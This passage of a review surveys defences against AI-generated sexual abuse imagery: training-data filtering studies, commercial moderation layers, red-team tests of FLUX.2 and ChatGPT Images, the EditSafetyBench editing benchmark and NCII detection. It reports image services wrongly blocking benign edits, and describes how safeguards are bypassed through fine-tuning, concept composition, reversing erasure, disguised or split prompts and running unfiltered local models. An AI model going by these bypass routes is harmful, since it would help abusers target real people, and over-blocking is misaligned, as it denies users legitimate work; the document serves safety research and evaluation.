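The main objection to banning models from hosting sites is that abusers will move elsewhere. Medeiros and colleagues found that 4chan users mentioned tools and models more often in July and August 2025, after Civitai banned models of real people in May. They suggest that the ban may have pushed sharing onto the forum. However, their data begin on 9 June, so they can't show how much sharing there was on 4chan before the ban. The researchers still regard Civitai's policy as proof that hosting companies can act effectively.

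The two positions conflict less over erasure than they seem to, because the proposed restrictions cover tools that copy a likeness or alter part of a photograph, and most erasure code does neither. A researcher could publish an erasure method and the erased model while withholding by-products that might help abusers, such as the copy of the model that Task Vector trains to draw nudity more often. Labeling a release "research only" is a weaker precaution. Tu, Feng and colleagues say they release *CE-SDWV* for research purposes only, but the code is public and anyone can still use it for something else.

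Qiwei and colleagues also recommend precautions for the research itself:

- Teams should involve experts on sexual violence and advocates for victims from the design stage, so that they don't have to guess how abusers behave.
- They should protect researchers who have to look at disturbing material, and accept that the work doesn't suit everyone.
- They should not build datasets from nude pictures that people did not agree to share.
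- They should look for ways to test safeguards without making abusive images, for example by using harmless substitutes.

Some researchers object that preventing abuse is a matter for the law. Qiwei and colleagues reply that laws take years to pass, while image generators change within weeks. They also argue that the field shares responsibility because inpainting, face-swapping and fine-tuning on individuals all appeared at its leading conferences. This argument applies most to researchers who make it easier to copy a person's likeness. Erasure researchers have contributed much less to the abuse, but they too may handle nude pictures and need to understand how abusers work.

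## Is it safer never to train the model on the concept?

Erasure starts with a model that has already learned the concept, and probes and retraining often bring the concept back. Training-data filtering removes pictures of the concept before training begins. If the model never learns to draw something, an odd prompt should have nothing to recover, and a user who downloads the weights finds no safeguard to delete. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) notes that filtering has been described as the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted abilities, and tests how well it works. It finds that automatic filters miss some of the pictures and that a model can combine things it has seen only separately.

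### Stable Diffusion 2

A training-data filter is usually a classifier that scores every picture, and the developer discards those above a chosen score. Stability AI took this approach for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late 2022. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes removing adult content using a detector from LAION, the non-profit that compiled the training set.

The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the aim was to protect children, because an open model should not contain both children and sexual content. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Some users called this censorship. Mostaque replied that they could add such content back by fine-tuning, and so conceded that the filter would not restrict anyone who downloaded the model.

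The filter also discarded many harmless pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to generate people. Within weeks the company loosened the filter, trained the model further, and released the result as version 2.1.

Version 2.0 could still produce nudity. In the test by Gandikota and colleagues, it did so about half as often as version 1.4, but more often than version 1.4 did after erasure with ESD. The test doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because Stability AI also changed the text encoder in version 2.0.

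### How much does filtering achieve?

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *No Safe Dose* by training the same model several times and varying only the training pictures. They used a classifier to find unsafe pictures in nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate and weapons. They then gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 90% of them meant to produce unsafe pictures.

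| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original data) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering the original data therefore prevented about a fifth of the unsafe pictures. The paper calls the increase from 1.2% to 20.6% a seventeenfold amplification, which is misleading because the model still produced 16.6% unsafe pictures when trained without any of the flagged ones. With harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe pictures, so only people who used provocative prompts would have noticed a difference.

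The share of unsafe pictures in the training set affected the output more than their number did. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a set of one million instead of eight million raised the unsafe share of the output from 20.6% to 26.2%. Filtering had no measurable effect on general picture quality.

Filtering the training data worked best for concepts a model must see to draw. Sexual content and nudity in generated images increased most consistently with the share of unsafe training data, while hate and self-harm showed no clear connection to it. A filter can detect exposed skin in a training image, but a hateful scene may consist entirely of objects that are harmless in other contexts.

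Unsafe pictures that the filter missed do not seem to explain the 16.6% that remained. When the researchers repeated the training with only pictures that four classifiers all labelled safe, the rate fell only to 13.6%. They conclude that the model was probably combining safe parts into unsafe pictures. Some of the remainder may also depend on how strictly a classifier defines "unsafe", because the four classifiers gave rates from about 9% to 19% for the same filtered model.

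### Combining concepts

A model trained on pictures of penguins and pictures of top hats, but never the two together, may still be able to draw a penguin in a top hat. Researchers call this composition. It is one of the main reasons text-to-image models are useful, since most prompts describe something that no training picture shows exactly.

Because of composition, removing only the illegal pictures is also not enough. American law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. A model can learn each part of this definition from lawful pictures, one from family photographs and the other from adult pornography. It may then be able to combine them without having seen an illegal picture.

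A developer who wants to prevent this by filtering has to remove at least one of the two parts. Stability AI chose to remove adult content. Creţu and colleagues instead studied removing images of children, partly because an age limit is easier to define than sexually explicit conduct. An earlier team removed images of people altogether and could not get its model to draw any people, but few customers would want such a model.

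### A test with a harmless stand-in

The researchers could not test for CSAM itself, because making it is illegal even for research. They used the concept of a child wearing glasses instead, with the glasses representing the sexual content. They chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

They used two sets of captioned web pictures, one with 2.3 million pictures of all kinds and the other with 34 million pictures that contain faces. For each set, they trained one model from scratch on all the pictures and another on those left after filtering out pictures of children. People then judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

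#### Measuring difficulty

No one can test every possible prompt, so the researchers ask how many attempts a user would need. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The difficulty is the smallest n for which this reaches a chosen probability. For example, if the chosen probability is 90% and r is 0.5, three attempts give 87.5% and four give 93.8%, so the difficulty is 4. If filtering cuts r to 0.2, the difficulty rises to 11. The filter prevents more than half of the successes, but the user needs only seven more attempts.

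The study uses 95% as the chosen probability, so even a success rate of one in a thousand gives a difficulty of only about 3,000 requests. A hosted service could notice that many suspicious requests and block the account, but nobody monitors a model running on a private computer.

An open-weight model also allows the user to alter the model first. The researchers therefore compare the total time with a limit that the developer chooses, such as 20 years:

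t₁ + t₂ × n ≥ limit

Here t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, and t₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture. They argue that for an open-weight model to be secure, altering it successfully should take about as much effort as training a new one. At present it usually takes less than an hour.

#### What the detectors missed

Creţu and colleagues first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children automatically, including programs that estimate age from faces, models that answer questions about a picture, and searches for words in captions. The best one combined a model that processes both picture and caption with a list of 556 words for children, and it found 94% of the pictures of children in a hand-labelled sample.

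That method also wrongly flagged 35% of the sampled pictures that showed people but no children. Applied to the smaller training set, it removed 27% of all the pictures, although only about 7% contained a child. By the researchers' estimates, roughly three in four of the pictures it removed showed no child, and about 9,800 pictures of children remained. On the larger set, the method found only 87% of the pictures of children and left about 519,000 in place.

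Checking each picture takes about 0.17 seconds, so one processor would need around ten years to check a training set of two billion pictures. A large company could split the work across a thousand processors and finish in about four days, but a small developer might not be able to afford that.

#### What the filtered models could still draw

Raters were clearly less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses. But a 95% chance of getting such a picture took only 12 attempts with the smaller training set and 9 with the larger one. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% to 24%, so even the better-protected model produced the picture in more than a fifth of attempts. When a program improved the prompts automatically, the number of attempts needed fell to 9 and 7.

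Filtering made the children in these pictures look older. Raters put their average age at about 7.5 with the unfiltered models and about 15 with the filtered ones. After adjusting for picture quality and style, the gap was more than seven years with ordinary prompts and at least six with the improved prompts. But a fifteen-year-old is still legally a child, and because the average was so close to 18, some of the successes depended on a rater's guess about whether a teenager was an adult.

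Fine-tuning the filtered models on 1,000 images removed most of the protection. With the larger training set, the difficulty was then the same as for the unfiltered model, and with the smaller set it was one attempt higher. The age gap shrank to about three years.

The researchers also fine-tuned models to depict a particular child, using public photographs of three child actors. Filtering made no significant difference to whether the images looked like that child. The test was small, with five raters from the research team, but the outcome is unsurprising because the likeness comes from the photographs. The team kept the pictures and the actors' names private, and later wrote that direct consent from the children and their parents would have been better.

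#### Perfect filtering

A better detector would leave fewer children in the data, so the researchers also asked what would happen if a filter missed nothing. They used Sprigatito, a cartoon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not have seen the character, just as if a filter had removed every picture of it.

Prompts alone never produced the character Sprigatito, even when they described it in detail. But after the researchers fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed it wearing glasses. The name might have helped the model, because "gatito" is Spanish for "small cat", so the researchers repeated the training with the letters of the name scrambled. This time, 85 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

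So perfect filtering protected well against prompts but hardly at all against fine-tuning. The experiment covers one cartoon character, and only one researcher judged the results, but the success rates are too high for occasional misjudgements to change the conclusion.

### What else the filtered models lost

Filtering can damage related concepts much as erasure does. Pictures of playgrounds often include children, so filtering out pictures of children also removes many pictures of playgrounds. With the larger training set, the filtered model drew recognisable playgrounds less often. This did not happen with the smaller set, probably because it included many pictures without people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained after filtering.

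Filtering also affected images of young women, though less obviously. The filtered models drew a recognisable woman as often as before, but the women they drew for "mother" looked older. With the larger set, their images for "woman" and "mother" also looked more like paintings and less like photographs. A filter that cannot reliably tell a woman of 20 from a girl of 17 will discard many young adults, so the model learns mainly from older ones.

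A less strict filter, with fewer false alarms, prevented some of these changes. But with the smaller set, it made playgrounds rarer in the pictures and mothers more stylised, which the stricter filter had not done. The usual measure of overall picture quality reflected hardly any of these changes.

### How far do the results carry over?

CSAM differs from a picture of a child in glasses in ways that could affect the result. The stand-in pictures always include a face, and the children in them are clothed. The illegal combination might be harder or easier for models to produce, and nobody can lawfully check. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research into better substitutes.

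The stand-in also mixes the effects of composition and imperfect filtering. Some of the children that the detector missed were probably wearing glasses, so a filtered model may have learned the combination from those images. The Sprigatito experiment is better evidence of composition, since pictures of that character rarely show it in glasses.

Commercial models train on billions of pictures, far more than the models in the study. The researchers expect filtering to protect commercial models less, because the same detector would miss more pictures of children, and filtering was easier to get around with their larger training set. But that set also had a higher proportion of children left in it, about 2% compared with 0.6% in the smaller one. Friedrich and colleagues found that the proportion of unsafe pictures matters more than their number, so a larger set with the same proportion might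 not weaken the protection. Larger models may still be better at combining concepts, which would also make filtering less effective.

### The case for filtering

Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, recommends filtering as one of many precautions. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several companies, asks developers to do three things with training data:

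- avoid sources known to contain CSAM;
- detect, remove and report any that gets through;
- keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content when training open-source models.

The guide gives each of these its higher grade, "significant", which it defines as a game-changing intervention. The results for glasses are hard to reconcile with that rating for the third measure, at least if filtering is the only defence. But Thorn's claim about how the measure works, that it makes abuse "more difficult", is more modest and is consistent with a difficulty of 12.

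Filtering also has benefits that the experiment with glasses did not measure. It makes a model less likely to produce illegal pictures in response to an innocent prompt. Removing actual abuse pictures from the training data also prevents the model from reproducing them, which would harm the victims again. A lawsuit now raises that concern about Grok. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports a survivor's allegation that the chatbot used photographs of her to generate new illegal images, and *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports the claim that xAI trained Grok on such material. The allegations are unproven, and Musk has denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok.

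Thorn's guide accepts that excessive cleaning of training data could make models worse at unrelated tasks. It also warns that detectors may work better for children with light skin than for those with dark skin, in which case a filter would protect children with dark skin less.

### What developers have promised

In April 2024, leading AI companies agreed to follow Thorn's principles. *Safety by Design*, Thorn's annual report on their progress (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), lists eleven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The companies promised to remove CSAM from their training data. On composition, the shared text commits them only to "addressing the risk" of having children alongside adult sexual content in that data, and lets them decide how.

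Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* specifically promises to separate the two kinds of picture, while Meta (2024) adopted the principles "to be applied as appropriate".

The progress report contains few details about composition:

| Company | What it reports doing with training data |
|---|---|
| Google | Removes CSAM by matching known files and using classifiers; found and reported some in 2025 |
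| Meta | Filters for CSAM, except in data that people have fully reviewed or that comes from platforms with their own screening |
| OpenAI | Removes CSAM and other harmful content |
| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity, but does not make image generators |
| Metaphysic | Separates sexual content from pictures of children; says its sexual-content detector is about 95% accurate and its age estimation is weaker |

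Only Metaphysic, which makes video effects for film studios, describes separating the two. Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose image generators reach far more people, describe removing illegal material, which does not stop a model from combining the two. They may do more than they disclose. Thorn did not audit any of these statements, and some companies, including Stability AI, answered by linking to their own reports.

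Some indirect evidence suggests that developers filter nudity. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The overall share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year, but the share showing nudity stayed flat. Other safeguards could also explain this, and a low rate of nudity doesn't show whether the developers separated nudity from images of children in the training data.

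### Filtering compared with erasure

Filtering takes less work if the developer does it before training, when it only requires checking the pictures. A developer who discovers the problem afterwards has to train the model again, which erasure avoids.

| | Training-data filtering | Erasure in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer must choose the concept | Before training | Any time before release |
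| Main cost | Checking every picture, and training again if a new concept comes up | Usually minutes to hours of computing |
| Unusual prompts | Find nothing if the filter was perfect and composition can't supply the concept | Often recover the concept, though less often with newer methods |
| Related concepts | Some become rarer or look different | Often lose accuracy or quality |
| Fine-tuning on pictures | Can teach the model the concept | Can bring the concept back |

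Friedrich and colleagues come closest to comparing the two directly. Besides filtering the data, they tried replacing CLIP's text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version trained to unlearn unsafe content. This resembles the erasure methods that change only the text encoder, except that they trained the rest of the model with the altered encoder from the start. The table shows the share of unsafe pictures.

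| | Original training data | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP encoder | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP encoder | 13.0% | 9.6% |

The safer encoder prevented more unsafe pictures than filtering did. Together they cut the share of unsafe pictures by 8.9 percentage points, nearly the sum of their separate effects, so each seems to stop pictures that the other misses. A developer who can use both has good reason to do so.

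Neither filtering the training data nor erasing the concept holds up well once training resumes. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on attractive pictures that all four classifiers labelled safe. For the model trained on filtered data, the share of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest the extra training made the model more capable and realistic in general. Its unsafe share was still 6.9 percentage points lower than that of the model with the most unsafe training data, but the gap had been 9.8 points before fine-tuning. Developers who fine-tune a model before releasing it, as many do, should test it again afterwards even if nothing in the new data looks dangerous.

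Friedrich and colleagues still consider training-time measures more durable for open-weight models than filters around the request, which users can delete. Filtering the training data may have another advantage over erasure. A user can undo ESD without any pictures, by reversing its training. If a model never learned the concept and can't assemble it from things it did learn, someone has to supply examples. That is harder in principle, but 200 pictures were enough to teach a model Sprigatito.

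The Sprigatito result is another reason to doubt Liu and Zhang's conclusion that erased concepts are merely dormant, because in that case fine-tuning taught a model something it had never seen.

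## What do deployed services rely on, and how well does it work?

A company that hosts an image generator can check everything users send and the model returns, so it doesn't have to depend on erasure. In documents from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Google, Black Forest Labs and xAI describe different combinations of these checks, filtered training data, safety training and penalties for users. Only Black Forest Labs reports suppressing concepts in the model's weights.

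### The layers of a commercial service

OpenAI gives the fullest account, in the system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for ChatGPT Images 2.5. A request goes through four stages:

1. A language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator.
2. A second model, trained to reason about the policies and the user's intent, checks the prompt and any uploaded picture, separately and together.
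3. The image generator makes the picture.
4. The second model checks the picture before the user sees it.

Checking the upload and the prompt together matters for editing, because each can be harmless by itself while the combination is harmful. For example, a request to show someone in a swimsuit is ordinary for a clothing catalogue but abusive when the photograph shows a classmate.

The company can also act against the user. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal pictures and runs a classifier made by Thorn to find new ones. OpenAI bans anyone who tries to upload or generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. A team of investigators looks for banned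 users who return with new accounts. OpenAI says American law prevents it from testing its safeguards with real or simulated CSAM, so it can't directly measure how well they block such material.

Google describes similar layers in less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists training-data filtering, safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and safety filters in the finished product, but gives no figures for how well they work. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* adds that filters check both uploaded and generated pictures. For a related model, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes removing pornographic and violent material from the training data "on a case-by-case basis", so it is unclear how much remains.

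The company behind Grok has published more about its rules than about its technology. Its usage policy of August 2026, issued under the name SpaceXSI (2026), forbids users to undress real people or otherwise show them in a sexual context. Users who break the rules can lose their accounts, and the company reports suspected CSAM to NCMEC. In xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), the company promises to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid report, which people can file without an account. Reporting helps only after the picture exists and the person shown has found it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes training the chat model to refuse clearly unlawful requests, but it does not cover the image generator.

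Grok also shows that a company may restrict a generator on one platform but not on another. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's pictures on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. By then, only paying users could create images on X, so a change in users may explain part of the fall. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures, including full nudity. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI later said it had deployed new safeguards against such images.

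### Suppressing concepts before release

Black Forest Labs releases the weights of its FLUX models, so it can't rely on its own servers to check every request. According to its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company filtered nudity, pornography and known CSAM out of the training data for FLUX.2, then fine-tuned the model in several rounds. The fine-tuning involves "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model" and covers both new pictures and edits of uploaded ones. That fits the definition of concept erasure, although the company doesn't name its method or list the concepts.

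| Developer | What it reports doing to the trained model | Reports suppressing concepts in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training it not to produce harmful output | No |
| Google | Safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No |
| xAI | Training its chat model to refuse clearly unlawful requests | No |
| Black Forest Labs | Several rounds of fine-tuning against NCII and CSAM | Yes |

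A company with a "no" in the table may still have used erasure. Safety training can also make a model less likely to draw a subject without anyone calling it erasure.

Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test the FLUX.2 models before, during and after the fine-tuning. Cinder used nearly 4,000 prompts. Some were open requests for illegal pictures, while others were disguised or split into harmless parts. The editing tests included requests to undress someone, make someone look younger or merge several people into one scene. Human reviewers judged whether each result was potential NCII or CSAM and, for NCII, whether the person was still identifiable.

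The fine-tuning cut the number of successful requests by 77% to 98%, depending on the model. The released models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models. The smallest models, which people are most likely to run on their own computers, failed least often.

These are the best results any developer has reported for suppression in a modern editor, but it is hard to estimate risk from them. Black Forest Labs shows failure rates only relative to the worst model in the comparison, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so a reader can't tell how often a request succeeds. The company also commissioned the tests and used the early ones to improve the models. The figures don't apply to its newer model, FLUX 3, on sale in the European Union from 16 July (Black Forest Labs, 2026).

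The tests also left out fine-tuning by users. Black Forest Labs expects its suppression to make harmful fine-tuning harder. This is plausible, but research on erasure gives reason for doubt, because objects erased with ESD came back after a few minutes of training. The company says ordinary filters would catch nearly all the remaining failures, and its licences for the most capable models require filters. But it released two of the smaller models under Apache 2.0, a general software licence that doesn't require them, and nobody can see whether a private user keeps the filters switched on.

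### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI tested its whole system with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. The table shows some of the results for the main version of ChatGPT Images 2.5.

| Type of prompt | Harmless picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence or gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
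| Other, including compromising pictures of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

Most prompts about violence led to a harmless picture, whereas sexual prompts failed mainly because the checks blocked them. Without those checks, as in a stolen or published copy of the model, users might get many more sexual pictures.

The rate of 0.52% is less precise than it looks. All the published percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193, in which 0.52% is one picture. If the set was that size, the true rate for similar prompts could be close to 3%, and the previous version would have let through four pictures. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two versions in unsafe pictures shown.

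The formula that Creţu and colleagues applied to filtered models can be used to estimate how many attempts a persistent user would need at such rates. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the user would need 575 attempts at a 0.52% success rate and 99 at 3%. The formula treats attempts as independent, but in practice a user can build on one that nearly worked. However, a hosted service can notice dozens of blocked requests from one account and suspend that account, which no one can do when the model runs on a private computer.

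OpenAI doesn't report edits of uploaded photographs separately. It groups requests that include a picture under "other", along with religious satire and much else, so the table doesn't show how often the system would undress a real person. OpenAI has since published a system card for a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.6, according to its *Deployment safety*.

### An outside test of image editors

Yang and colleagues compared editing services more broadly. Their benchmark, EditSafetyBench, contains 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, spread evenly over 11 categories of risk. They combined each picture with the same nine instructions, which gave 5,940 requests. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the brightness. Three aimed to reduce risk, for example by blurring sensitive details, and three asked for unsafe content to be added or emphasised. Because the instructions were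 the same for every picture, any difference in results between safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures.

The researchers sent every request to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, the December 2025 version of Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor, and a local copy of the open-weight Qwen model behind that editor. The table shows how many requests each system blocked.

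| Picture and instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, hosted | Qwen, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture, neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe picture, risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe picture, unsafe | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe picture, neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe picture, risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe picture, unsafe | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

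Gemini and GPT responded mainly to the text instruction. Overall, Gemini blocked 87.1% of unsafe instructions and GPT blocked 81.6%, with almost no difference between safe and unsafe pictures. When the instruction was neutral, they allowed more than three-quarters of the edits to unsafe pictures.

Whether a service should block a neutral edit depends on the picture. Brightening a news photograph of a war does no new harm, but sharpening a stolen intimate picture makes it more useful to whoever is spreading it. The services also blocked about a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe picture safer, which could stop someone from blurring a victim's face before reporting a picture.

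GPT was inconsistent even in how it responded to text. It blocked one of the three unsafe instructions every time but let another through a third of the time, although OpenAI's moderation tool gave both the same risk score. The researchers suspect that particular words triggered the refusals.

Across all the benign edits, including requests to make unsafe pictures safer, Gemini blocked 14.0% and GPT 11.5%. On 200 ordinary photographs unrelated to any risk category, the rates fell to 3.6% and 0.7%, so everyday users would see fewer mistakes. The paper compares these rates with the overall figures, but the fair comparison is with safe pictures alone, for which the benchmark's rates were about 10.9% and 7.0%. GPT also blocked fewer unsafe instructions on the ordinary photographs, only 68.5%, so a harmless-looking upload seems to make it more likely to allow an unsafe edit. This is worrying because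 nudification usually starts from such a photograph.

### Why sexual pictures were handled best

The services blocked edits to unsafe sexual pictures much more often than edits to other unsafe pictures. Averaged over all nine instructions, GPT blocked 85.2% of edits to unsafe sexual pictures, compared with 39.6% for safe pictures in the same category. Gemini's rates were 75.6% and 34.8%. There was no such difference for hateful pictures, where GPT blocked 31.9% of edits to unsafe ones and 34.1% of edits to safe ones.

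Yang and colleagues attribute this to classifiers for sexual content, which companies have used for more than a decade. These classifiers can check for exposed bodies, but hate and political manipulation depend on context that may not be visible in the image. Companies' written policies didn't reliably predict what their services blocked. The researchers read OpenAI's policy as prohibiting political content and Google's as not addressing it, yet GPT blocked about 30% of edits to unsafe political pictures, while Gemini blocked 65%.

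Recognising nudity in an upload does not by itself stop nudification. The nine instructions were general enough to fit any picture, so none directly asked a service to undress the person in it. The researchers also recorded only whether a service returned a picture, so some of the requests it allowed may have produced nothing harmful.

Yang and colleagues tested older versions of these services. By the time their paper appeared, Google had released Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and OpenAI had released ChatGPT Images 2.5, which addresses the weakness the benchmark found by checking the picture and prompt together. The tests also used developer interfaces, and the companies' own apps may have different checks. Newer services should beat these results, and the benchmark is easy to rerun.

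### What the two Qwen editors show

The hosted Qwen editor blocked 7.2% of unsafe instructions, and the local model blocked none. Both use the same underlying model, so the blocking must come from the software around it, and anyone who downloads the model doesn't get that protection.

Alibaba's hosted editor never openly refused a request. It blocked requests only with unexplained error messages, which persisted when the researchers tried again. They attribute the blocks to basic text filtering, but their figures are more consistent with a filter on pictures. The editor blocked 11% to 12.3% of requests with unsafe pictures, whatever the instruction, and about 2% or less of those with safe pictures. It blocked 61.9% of sexual pictures, and these made up nearly half of its blocks on unsafe pictures. Alibaba probably checks uploads for nudity and does little other filtering.

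The local model scored zero, but a model with perfect erasure would get the same score. Such a model never refuses a request; it returns a picture without the concept, and EditSafetyBench counts any returned picture as an allowed request. The benchmark therefore measures the safeguards around a model well but can't detect any in its weights, which a tester can find only by looking at the pictures. In their tests, Cinder's reviewers did record when a model ignored the request, cropped the picture or obscured part of it.

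### Checking whether a tool can make NCII

Unlike OpenAI, a host such as Hugging Face runs many thousands of demos that other people wrote. In response to the study of its Spaces, some critics said that no one could moderate so much arbitrary code. In August 2026, Bouchaud and Faddoul responded with a prototype that ignores the code and tests what each demo does.

The prototype flags a demo only if the result is sexual and the person in the uploaded photograph is still recognisable by their face. It doesn't flag demos for nudity alone, because a demo may serve people who make explicit pictures of invented or consenting subjects.

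The second check can use existing face-recognition software, such as ArcFace, which turns each face into a list of numbers. A common way to compare two lists, a and b, is

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For example, if the list for the uploaded face is (0.6, 0.8) and the list for the face in the result is (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.96. If the list for the face in the result is (1, 0), the similarity is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the program would treat the first result as the same person and the second as someone else.

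The prototype needs to operate the demos automatically. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% (about 46) use Gradio, a toolkit that lets programs as well as people send requests to a demo. A host would need another method for the rest.

Bouchaud and Faddoul report that the system found "multiple" Spaces able to undress anyone in a photograph. They don't say how many and give no error rates, so the result shows that such a test is feasible, but not how many harmful demos it would miss or how many harmless ones it would flag.

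They also describe several gaps. Any threshold for facial similarity is arbitrary. A nudity detector would miss some of the abuse they recorded earlier, which involved clothed people in sexual poses. A demo that makes pictures of celebrities from their names alone has no uploaded face to compare, though software that recognises famous people could help.

The test still matches the definition of NCII more closely than a plain nudity filter does, because it also checks for an identifiable person. It doesn't check for consent, but a host could reasonably ignore that gap for a public demo that undresses anyone on request without checking who they are. A service could also run the test on individual results, allowing nudes of invented people and blocking those that keep an uploaded face.

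### Correcting a picture instead of refusing it

Filters frustrate users when they block harmless requests, and a company that gets too many complaints may loosen its filters. *SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proposes repairing an unsafe picture instead of withholding it. Its model takes the prompt and the finished picture, writes an assessment and produces a safer version. It repeats the process on each new version until it finds nothing left to change.

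To train it, the researchers generated pictures from 27,253 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged each picture and rewrote the prompt where necessary. The researchers then generated a new picture from the rewritten prompt and repeated the process for up to four rounds. They used the resulting sequences to train an existing model that can both interpret and edit pictures.

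The next table compares SafeEditor with two methods that alter the prompt before generation. All three were tested with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P and a set of 200 sexual prompts. A higher CLIP score means the picture fits the original prompt better.

| Method | Unsafe pictures | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 14.7% | 33.6 |
| PromptGuard | 3.1% | 25.1 |
| SAFREE | 6.2% | 32.3 |
| SafeEditor | 5.7% | 32.6 |

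SafeEditor removed about three-fifths of the unsafe pictures, and its output matched the prompts almost as well as before. PromptGuard removed more but often returned pictures far from what the prompt requested. Part of that mismatch is unavoidable, since a safe picture can't fully match a prompt for nudity.

The researchers also report that SafeEditor wrongly rejected at most 0.35% of harmless pictures in any of three test sets, while three of the four filters they tested wrongly rejected between 10% and 38%. The comparison favours SafeEditor, because they counted a mistake only if it still rejected the picture after three rounds of editing. A harmless picture that it altered unnecessarily and then accepted would count as a success. The fourth filter, GuardT2I, wrongly rejected only 0.8% to 1.2%, so a well-adjusted filter can also avoid most wrong rejections. GPT-4o judged both the training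 pictures and the results, which may also have favoured SafeEditor, because it was trained on GPT-4o's judgements.

Correction seems better than refusal when someone requests a violent scene by accident, but it could do harm when the picture is a photograph of a real person. One of SafeEditor's training examples moves from a nude figure to revealing clothes and then to full dress. A system that stopped one round early would give an abuser a picture of the person in revealing clothes, much like those from Grok. SafeEditor's tests covered only pictures generated from prompts. A service that adopts the idea should probably still refuse outright any request to undress someone in an uploaded photograph.

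### Protecting photographs in advance

All these safeguards depend on the company whose tool the abuser chooses. Faint noise added to a photograph before posting goes with it into any tool, including open-weight models with no filters.

Many editors begin by compressing the uploaded picture, and one way to protect a photograph is to disrupt that step. The program looks for a small change δ to the photograph x that gives it the compressed form of some unrelated picture y:

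minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖², with no pixel changing by more than ε

E is the network that compresses the image. A viewer sees the same photograph, but the editing model works from something closer to y, which could be a plain grey square, so its edit should be spoiled. A larger ε makes the protection stronger but the noise easier to see.

This protection is hard to make last. The program calculates the noise δ for a particular network, and a different editor may encode the same photograph almost normally. Websites also shrink and recompress uploads, which can remove faint patterns. *MetaCloak-JPEG* addresses this problem, as its name indicates. Protecting against other editors is harder, because the noise is fixed when the photograph is posted and an abuser can wait for a newer editor.

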